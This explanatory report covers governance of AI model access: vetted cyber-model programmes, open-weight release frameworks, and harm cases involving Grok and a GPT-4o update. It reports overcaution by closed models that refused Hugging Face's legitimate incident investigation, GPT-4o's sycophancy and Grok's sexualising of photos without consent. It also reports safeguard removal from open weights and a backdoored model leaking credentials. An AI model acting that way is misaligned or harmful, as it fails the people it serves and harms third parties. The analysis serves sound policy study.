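Gorsky worries mainly about timing. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and African countries can't train enough specialists or build enough data centres by then. In the latest national counts, from 2023, Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals and the United States had 482,985. Gorsky therefore recommends sharing threat intelligence and negotiating with the companies that hold the models, instead of trying to build an African equivalent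 in time.

African users benefit when Microsoft or Google fixes its products, because the fixes reach customers everywhere. But Huawei built an estimated 70% of Africa's 4G networks, and Anthropic bars Huawei from its models. A phone user in Lagos may therefore get a safer browser while the network behind it does not get the same check. Since October, African organisations and researchers have been able to apply for verification wherever Anthropic offers its services. This weakens the complaint about access but not the one about staff.

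### Who decides

Anthropic's choice of partners also affected competition and national security. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got the model before most other security companies, and JPMorganChase got it before most other banks. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Mosk compares the programme to an export control set by a private company, because it left out Chinese and Russian firms while helping mostly American ones secure their software.

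There are reasonable arguments for letting the developer choose who gets access. It knows the model best, and in April no law governed the choice. Giving access to the makers of widely used software also protects far more people than giving it to the same number of firms that use the software. But applicants have little recourse, although those rejected may reapply after a week. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

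Government involvement did not make access more predictable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a 12 June order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to turn off both models for all customers. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and objected that the method had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government reversed the decision after 18 days. Until then, vetted defenders had no access to Mythos 5 because of a concern about the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version.

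### Findings outrun fixes

By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic said the limit on security was now how fast people could check and fix them. Large companies seem to have kept up. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single version of Firefox. Mosk found no slowdown in the partners' fixes for flaws reported through one large disclosure programme, and could rule out one of more than about 13%. That measure leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed or published yet.

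Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have struggled more, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The company's public count of flaws its models found in open-source software shows a growing backlog. The May figures come from a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
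| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers patched a little over three flaws a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic may miss some patches and some of its unchecked reports may be wrong. But Anthropic also had more than 28,000 possible flaws that it had not yet reported and that nobody outside the company had reviewed.

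*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) explains why a better model doesn't solve this by itself. The cost of a fix includes finding the flaw, checking it, preparing a patch and getting the maintainers to review and release it. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $50,000, and 900 are genuine. If checking takes 2 hours per report and fixing takes 10 hours per genuine flaw, at $100 an hour, labor costs $1.1 million. Each fix then costs about $1,280, and would still cost about $1,220 if the model were free.

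Anthropic has funded the later stages, including $35 million in credits announced in August for groups that secure open-source software. Credits pay for a model's work, but volunteers still have to review the patches, and until they do, the list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to a thief.

### How long the head start lasts

Mythos Preview was ahead of other models, but not for long. Mosk reports that it scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn flaws into working attacks, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. But GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks on AISI's simulated corporate network, and by August the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also completed the attack on that network once.

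A head start helps only if defenders use it to get fixes installed. Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws in one release and send it to users, so a few months made a large difference. That time helped much less for a small open-source library whose maintainers had hundreds of reports waiting, or for network equipment that owners rarely update. A developer planning another limited release could give small open-source projects paid reviewers along with the model, and decide when to release it more widely based partly on how many of the serious flaws have been fixed.

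## Open-weight models, where access cannot be withdrawn

When the US government objected to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch both models off for every customer because they ran as a hosted service. A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but once people have downloaded them, it can't withdraw access.

### What a developer loses

In 2026, Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that such monitoring is harder with open weights because the model can run on the user's own hardware. Suspending an account doesn't stop someone who has a copy of the model. The developer also can't make people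 install updates, and a criminal who benefits from a flaw will keep the old version.

The developer also loses control over the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, listed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. An altered copy can harm the people who use it. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an Alibaba model, which then leaked a software project's credentials when triggered. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing it, because tests show how a file behaves but not where it came from.

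Safeguards trained into a model come with the weights, but users can remove them. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the Financial Times stripped them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. The creator of one removal tool said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

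### Lower capability thresholds for open weights

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt the usual steps of risk management to models that a developer can't recall. The framework, published in November, is the joint work of Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. A developer that follows it considers four things together:

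- the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and under what rules and oversight
- the threat source, which could be a malicious user, an operator's mistake or a fault in the model
- the enabling capability, meaning the abilities that make a particular harm possible
- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

The environment, the threats and the model's capability determine how much risk a release creates, while resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb. Whether a model is acceptable could therefore depend on how quickly organisations fix flaws. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no formula, so two careful developers could disagree about the same model.

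Tse and colleagues say that a model with open weights should reach a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, but they don't specify how much lower. Suppose the threshold for a hosted model is 60 points on a test of hacking skill, and an open-weight model scores 50 as released but 65 after a well-funded group retrains it. The developer should treat that model as over the threshold. Meta already applies part of this idea by retraining its models for cyber tests before it releases their weights.

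The framework divides the people who might misuse a model into four types:

| Type of actor | What they can do with published weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model as it is, with ready-made ways around its safeguards |
| Skilled developers | Retrain or edit it with public tools on a single server |
| Professional teams | Retrain it fully and build agent software around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's |

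If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified model, an ordinary user can download it without knowing how to remove the safeguards. A developer therefore can't dismiss a difficult modification just because few people could make it.

The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously retrains the model, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages, for example by admitting vetted researchers or offering a hosted service while considering publication. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it, so hosting platforms and other companies have to limit the damage.

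Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This is a serious omission, because a developer could shut down a hosted model that began to misbehave, but nobody could shut down every copy of a downloaded one.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai built it from the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, with further training, including practice at finding software flaws. Its ability to attack software grew faster than the company expected. The scores below come from Z.ai's own tests.

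| Model | Who can use it | Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone with the weights | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone with the weights | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone with the weights, since August | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted users | 83.8% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2 that Mosk reports for Claude Mythos Preview, although different testers produced the two scores.

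Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. Selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, and Z.ai then widened access through its own service. The company published the weights on 28 August, after two more weeks of safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Z.ai could enforce that rule on its own service, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

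A delay can still be useful if testers might find a reason to cancel publication, or if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Two weeks is very little time to fix flaws, given how slowly open-source projects were patching the ones Anthropic had reported. Staged access belongs to the yellow zone, but by the end of August GLM-5.3 was available on green-zone terms. That would be justified if the tests had shown that the risk from retrained copies was broadly acceptable, but Tse and colleagues cite no such result.

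Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that Z.ai seemed to be the first Chinese laboratory to cite safety as its reason for delaying the publication of weights. That is a real change in practice, though Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.ai, and Wagner gave feedback on it.

### Limiting access as capability rises

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, take a firmer position and advise against publishing the weights of frontier models at all. They propose a limit on access:

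X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X is the breadth of access, from 0, when nobody can use the model, to 1, when anyone can download it anonymously. B, the widest access allowed, depends on the model's capability (C), autonomy (A), how serious the consequences could be in its field of use (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). B stays level or falls as capability, autonomy or the seriousness of the consequences rises, and stays level or rises as demonstrated safety improves. B reaches zero at a maximum capability, beyond which nobody should build or deploy a model.

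Toh and Jain define B as the widest access that keeps risk within a limit set by a regulator:

B(C, A, D, S) = the largest X for which R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max

R is the expected risk and R_max is the limit. K is the strength of the remaining controls, such as identity checks and the power to cut users off. K falls as access widens and rises with demonstrated safety. Toh and Jain don't say how to calculate R. Suppose the limit is $1 billion of expected harm a year, and a model would cause $200 million with vetted users, $800 million as a public hosted service and $3 billion as a download. The regulator would then allow the hosted service but not the download. Real figures would be hard to get, since nobody has measured even the exposure multiplier of 2 that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assigns to open weights.

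In practice, a regulator would place each model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Capability | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI for Learning | Deliberately limited | Broad, and can be anonymous | Open |
| 2: AI for Exploration | Substantial, but below the frontier | Registration, identity checks and usage terms that tighten as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI | At or near the frontier | Vetted organisations, with records of use | Not public |

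The regulator rates the model separately on capability, autonomy, consequence, and use and safety, and the highest of the four ratings decides the tier. This avoids a weakness of the ECAR score, which lets low reach offset high capability. Autonomy has its own scale from 0, for a model that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create other agents. A rating of 3 or 4 pushes a model towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

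Toh and Jain base their advice on the point that testing the original model reveals little about altered copies. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Other researchers removed a closed model's protections through a service that let customers retrain it, but a provider can detect this misuse and cut the customer off.

They propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers. They accept that weights leak, that developers in some countries will publish anyway, and that restricting frontier models concentrates power. Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, are both Chinese, so a scheme without China would leave out some of the most capable open-weight models.

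### One model under both frameworks

Suppose a company wants to publish Model W, a coding model somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. It scores 35% on a test of turning software flaws into attacks, and 45% after testers retrain it. The best open-weight model already available reaches 40% after the same retraining. Model W can work for hours with authority to act on outside systems, and retraining removes its safeguards.

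Under Tse and colleagues' framework, the relevant score is 45%. Anyone could run Model W in any setting, so all four types of actor matter. Large software companies could probably fix flaws quickly, while hospitals and small open-source projects could not. The yellow zone seems right. Security partners would get access first, and the developer would publish the model only if tests showed that retrained copies pose an acceptable risk. But the developer could argue for green, because Model W is only slightly better than a model people already have.

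Under Toh and Jain's model, capability, consequence and intended use would all put Model W in Tier 2. Its autonomy rating of 3 would probably move it to Tier 3 and rule out publishing its weights. The company might release the weights without the agent software and claim a lower rating. Anyone could add similar software the next day, so a regulator would have to rate the autonomy that users could give the model. Many other Tier 2 models would then move up, and fewer would qualify for the open release that Toh and Jain allow in that tier.

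Better defences could move Model W from yellow to green, but Toh and Jain's rating does not account for resilience. The existing 40% model would not affect their rating either.

### The marginal-risk argument for openness

Supporters of open weights rely heavily on comparisons with existing models. They argue that if a new model only offers capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get, its marginal risk is small, and withholding it deprives honest users of a useful tool while barely hindering criminals.

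Defenders also use open-weight models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, leading closed models refused to help the company investigate because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights and argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Open weights can also reach defenders that vetted access programmes leave out. For example, Huawei, which Anthropic bars from its models, could use GLM-5.3 to check the network equipment it has sold across Africa.

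Dario Amodei disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and wrote that the opposite was at least as likely.

The marginal risk of an open release can look small or large depending on what is compared. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's broader estimate that open models trail closed ones on cyber by four to seven months, down from six to ten. A developer could cite these gaps to argue that an open release adds little to what exists, but that comparison leaves out access. Anthropic can filter requests to Opus 4.6 and close accounts, while someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own hardware can get round its safeguards.

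A better baseline is what people can already use without restrictions. GLM-5.3 added no new ability to build attacks compared with Mythos 5, but it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a large increase over the 32.2% scored by Kimi K3, which people could already download.

Some evidence suggests that critics exaggerate the danger from open weights. In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the model did not run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That result is reassuring about Kimi K3 but less informative about GLM-5.3, which came later and scored much higher.

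Even small increases in harm accumulate across releases. If each new open-weight model raised expected harm by 10% over what was already available, 12 releases would more than triple it. Each release also permanently raises the baseline for comparisons with rivals, because nobody can withdraw a published model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's description of the growing cyber abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

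Tse and colleagues accept this objection and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A fixed baseline, like those in the companies' frameworks, would make that review harder to avoid. Defenders' gains also accumulate, so a fair review would need to count flaws fixed with open models as well as attacks made with them.

### Removing cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Since a developer can't control access to a model after publishing its weights, it may choose to publish a less dangerous model. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its next open-weight model, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new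 Kimi model*.

On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, the restricted model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but that may not stop an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, two tries with the restricted model would succeed at least once 96% of the time, more often than one try with the unrestricted version. However, the failures probably cluster on the hardest tasks, where a second try would help less.

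A user can't reactivate knowledge that a model never learned, and Tse and colleagues describe filtering training data as one of the most durable defences. They cite studies in which filtered models resisted malicious retraining far better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training. But a user can still supply the missing information through documents or search tools, and a model with strong general coding skills would make that information easier to use. A stricter test would be to retrain both versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro on attack material and compare them again.

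Moonshot's standard would also allow an open-weight model to match the best closed model at hacking, because that would not extend the frontier, although it would give the ability to far more people. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than its predecessor. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the model can still identify security flaws, but less well than other advanced models.

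Removing the data probably makes the model less useful to defenders too, since they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Moonshot nevertheless argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention. Two months earlier, Z.ai had instead trained GLM-5.3 to be good at finding flaws, and relied on a short delay and safeguards that users could remove.

### Controls on hosting and compute

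Some control over a large model remains after its weights are published, because running it takes expensive hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each, the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many users will therefore pay a hosting company or rent servers. A hosting company can check its customers' identity, filter requests and close accounts, much as the original developer could. A company that only rents out servers sees less of what its customers do, but can still refuse to serve them.

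Some developers try to influence hosting companies through licences. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes a clause in GLM-5.3's licence that requires companies offering models as a service to pass Z.ai's security review before using the model commercially, if they and their affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over 12 months. Kimi K3's licence requires a commercial agreement from companies that run or retrain the model for others. GLM-5.3's revenue threshold exempts small hosts, which may have the weakest checks, and criminals are unlikely to respect a licence.

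Websites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope, could also remove dangerous copies or ask for identification before a download. Tse and colleagues see these sites and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control. They note that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

Governments can put pressure on some of the same companies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. In October, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find flaws. Such rules have the most effect before the weights are online, when there is still a single company to regulate.

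Hardware will also become less of an obstacle. Compressing GLM-5.3 to half a byte per parameter would cut the memory needed for its weights to about 380 gigabytes. A state or a rich criminal group can buy enough machines to run the full model without a hosting company. For everyone else, the hardware requirement remains a barrier until a smaller model can do the same work.

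## Widespread harm from models without exceptional capabilities

A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, but models that can be withdrawn can also cause harm. Two cases of harm from 2025 and 2026 involved hosted models that their developers could change within days, and neither depended on exceptional capabilities. One company put an image editor inside a social network, and the other changed the personality of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people used every week.

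### Grok's image editor on X

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button that let users edit any picture on X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users could also tag Grok's account and ask for changes to a photo, and Grok would post the result in public. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis.

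Requests to Grok for images soared on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

Most of the people in the pictures were not famous. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found public figures in only 6% of a sample of 20,000 images. In a separate sample of posts that mentioned Grok, which included ordinary questions as well as image requests, 95% were replies, nearly all under someone else's post. In several cases, a teenager posted a photo with a harmless request, and other users got Grok to sexualise the photo.

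### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, analyzed a random sample and applied the result to about 4.6 million images. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, and Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports one by the detection company Copyleaks.

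| Who counted | Period | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 images | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
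| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images from Grok's account | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | The images it observed | About one non-consensual sexualised image a minute |

Oh's rate implies about 1.4 million images in nine days, not far below the Times's figure. Copyleaks' rate is less than a hundredth of Oh's, but Copyleaks called its estimate conservative and counted only images it judged non-consensual. The estimate for children is less precise than the overall total because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

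Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* says that CCDH's count of 3 million sexualized Grok images includes people in swimwear, and that the group did not examine the original photos or establish consent. Some of the people shown may therefore have consented. Even so, the volume was unusually large. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the forum's figure counts videos and many of Grok's images were less explicit.

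### What the restrictions changed

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The following week, it said that nobody could use the account to show real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The total number of images had also fallen. The two restrictions came too close together to separate their effects.

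They had much less effect elsewhere. AI Forensics found that Grok's own app and website could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. In January, nine Reuters reporters asked Grok to sexualise photos of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases, and in 29 of 43 in a later test. The decline could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every equivalent request.

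Grok's maker did not fix the problem quickly. In June, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's site, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. As late as October, the British regulator Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

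### Which rule would have caught the problem

Grok's image editor would not have triggered the capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Those thresholds cover dangers such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, and people had already been using AI to create fake nude images for years.

A threshold based on user numbers would have covered X, and the EU effectively already had one. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks of their services. But *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

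British law comes closer to what was needed because it requires a new risk assessment before any significant change to a service, as Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. An editing button that works on everyone's photos seems to count as such a change. By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its duties. However, Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the law mainly covers content that users share or find through search.

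The most useful change would have been for every version of Grok to refuse to sexualise photos of real people. These requests are much easier to refuse than requests for help with phishing, because they are usually recognisable as harmful, while a phishing request can look like ordinary office work. The rival chatbots readily refused them. Letting people edit only their own photos on X would have prevented much of the public harassment, but users could still have uploaded other people's photos to the app.

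Removing images later is a poor substitute for preventing their generation. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, and images from deleted posts remained available at their direct URLs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Since December 2026, the EU has banned AI tools that create sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that removal after the harm is "not nearly enough". The ban applies regardless of a tool's capability or number of users, but many bikini pictures may not count as "sexually explicit".

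### The GPT-4o flattery update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, a fault known as sycophancy. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, though not all of them would have used the new version in the few days before OpenAI withdrew it.

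The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

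OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What OpenAI saw | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Expert testers | Some thought the behaviour felt "slightly off" | OpenAI released the update despite their doubts |
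| Safety tests that could block a release | No result that stopped the release | They focused mostly on malicious users |

A small trial could also easily miss rare harm, even with better measures. Suppose the update led one user in 100,000 to make a dangerous decision. A trial with 50,000 users would have a 61% chance of including no such case. If all 500 million weekly users had the update, about 5,000 would make a dangerous decision because of it.

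By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' doubts, and block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or flaws in personality. It also planned to offer optional early trials and to announce small updates more fully.

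There is much less evidence that the update hurt people than that it behaved badly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. That exchange shows how the model could have harmed a vulnerable person, but the user was only testing it. These early accounts don't establish how many people acted on such advice or became ill.

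No capability threshold would have stopped the April 2025 ChatGPT update, because a more flattering model is no better at making weapons or breaking into networks. OpenAI tested for severe risks only in models that might be at the frontier. A threshold based on the number of users would have covered ChatGPT long before the update, but it would have prevented this failure only if it required a new assessment for each change in behaviour as well as each new model.

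A sycophancy test that could block the release would probably have reduced the harm most. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour already discouraged flattery, and staff had discussed the risk. Releasing the update to 5% of users first would have cut the number exposed by 95% while the company watched for complaints. A staged release would also help with faults nobody has thought to test for, but the first users would still be exposed to them.

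### Where the cases fit among known incidents

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, published before the Grok case, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases whose staff review entries by hand. Two researchers trained together on a tenth of the sample, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident, they recorded up to two kinds of harm, up to two affected groups, and every contributing failure.

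| Source of failure | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and testing | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |

Some incidents appear in more than one row. The most common harms were to people's autonomy, a category that includes impersonation. Most incidents harmed people who were not using the system, whereas an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite.

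The Grok case fits the main pattern, since malicious users harmed people who had not chosen to use the tool. However, xAI controlled Grok and could have changed it at any time, whereas the tools that Li and colleagues could identify behind fake nude images used open-source models. The GPT-4o update belongs to a less common group, in which a fault in development or testing puts users themselves at risk.

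These counts are a poor guide to how often each harm happens. Li and colleagues think that striking events such as deepfakes may be over-reported, while failed safeguards may go unreported because companies have little reason to disclose them. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The researchers also assumed that harm had occurred when a report didn't establish whether it had. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they assumed this was the wrong decision. Their totals therefore mix actual and possible harm.

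Incident counts also do not measure the size of each incident. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which Li and colleagues did not use, has one entry for about 3 million Grok images (OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026)) and another for the Reuters test of fewer than 100 prompts (OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026)).

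### Catastrophic and everyday harm

A defender of the companies' frameworks could reply that they exist to prevent rare catastrophes, so they left these two cases out of scope deliberately. That choice has a good reason behind it, because nobody can recall a released pathogen, whereas OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model within days and learn from the mistake. Incident records also can't show that catastrophic risks deserve less attention, because they only cover harms that have already happened. Li and colleagues themselves accept that some work on existential risk is essential.

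This defends the thresholds well, but it does not justify weak protection against other harms. OpenAI acknowledged that its process for reviewing behaviour was less robust and less formal than its process for the severe risks it tracked. Platform law was supposed to fill the gap at X, but X never assessed Grok in its EU risk reports, and British law did not cover image creation in the standalone service. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) criticises governance more broadly for concentrating on models and neglecting the incentives and oversight of the institutions that deploy them. A company that limits its framework to catastrophes can answer this criticism only if another process covers ordinary harm and can stop a release.

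The two kinds of risk also overlap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. Flattery is much less serious than a loss of human control, but either could arise because a developer trained a model to behave in unintended ways and did not notice before release. The GPT-4o update is therefore modest evidence about a risk that frontier frameworks do claim to cover.

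Scoring common harms and catastrophes together would not help much. Someone would have to decide how many sexualised images count as much as a small chance of an epidemic, and the score would hide that judgement. It would be better to keep capability thresholds for catastrophes and require companies with very large audiences to reassess their products before significant changes. Deciding which changes are significant would be difficult. OpenAI, for example, didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

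## How these frameworks are tested

A framework for deciding who may use a model can fail in several ways, and each needs its own test. Two assessors may score the same model differently, or the score may predict later harm poorly. The safeguards the framework requires may not work, or the people who use it may decide no better than they would without it.

| Question | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
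| Do two assessors give the same score? | Separate scoring of the same cases | A second rater's check of seven ratings in Ansari's study of limits on inference compute |
| Does the score predict harm? | Comparison of scores with later outcomes | A danger score for coding agents, checked against 5,000 recorded runs |
| Do the required controls work? | Simulated attacks, audits and exercises | 50 attack attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 under each set of safeguards |
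| Does the framework improve decisions? | Comparison of decisions with and without it | 21 people who revised a risk plan after using an assessment tool |

### Agreement between assessors

Two assessors who rate nearly everything "low" will agree most of the time by luck. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

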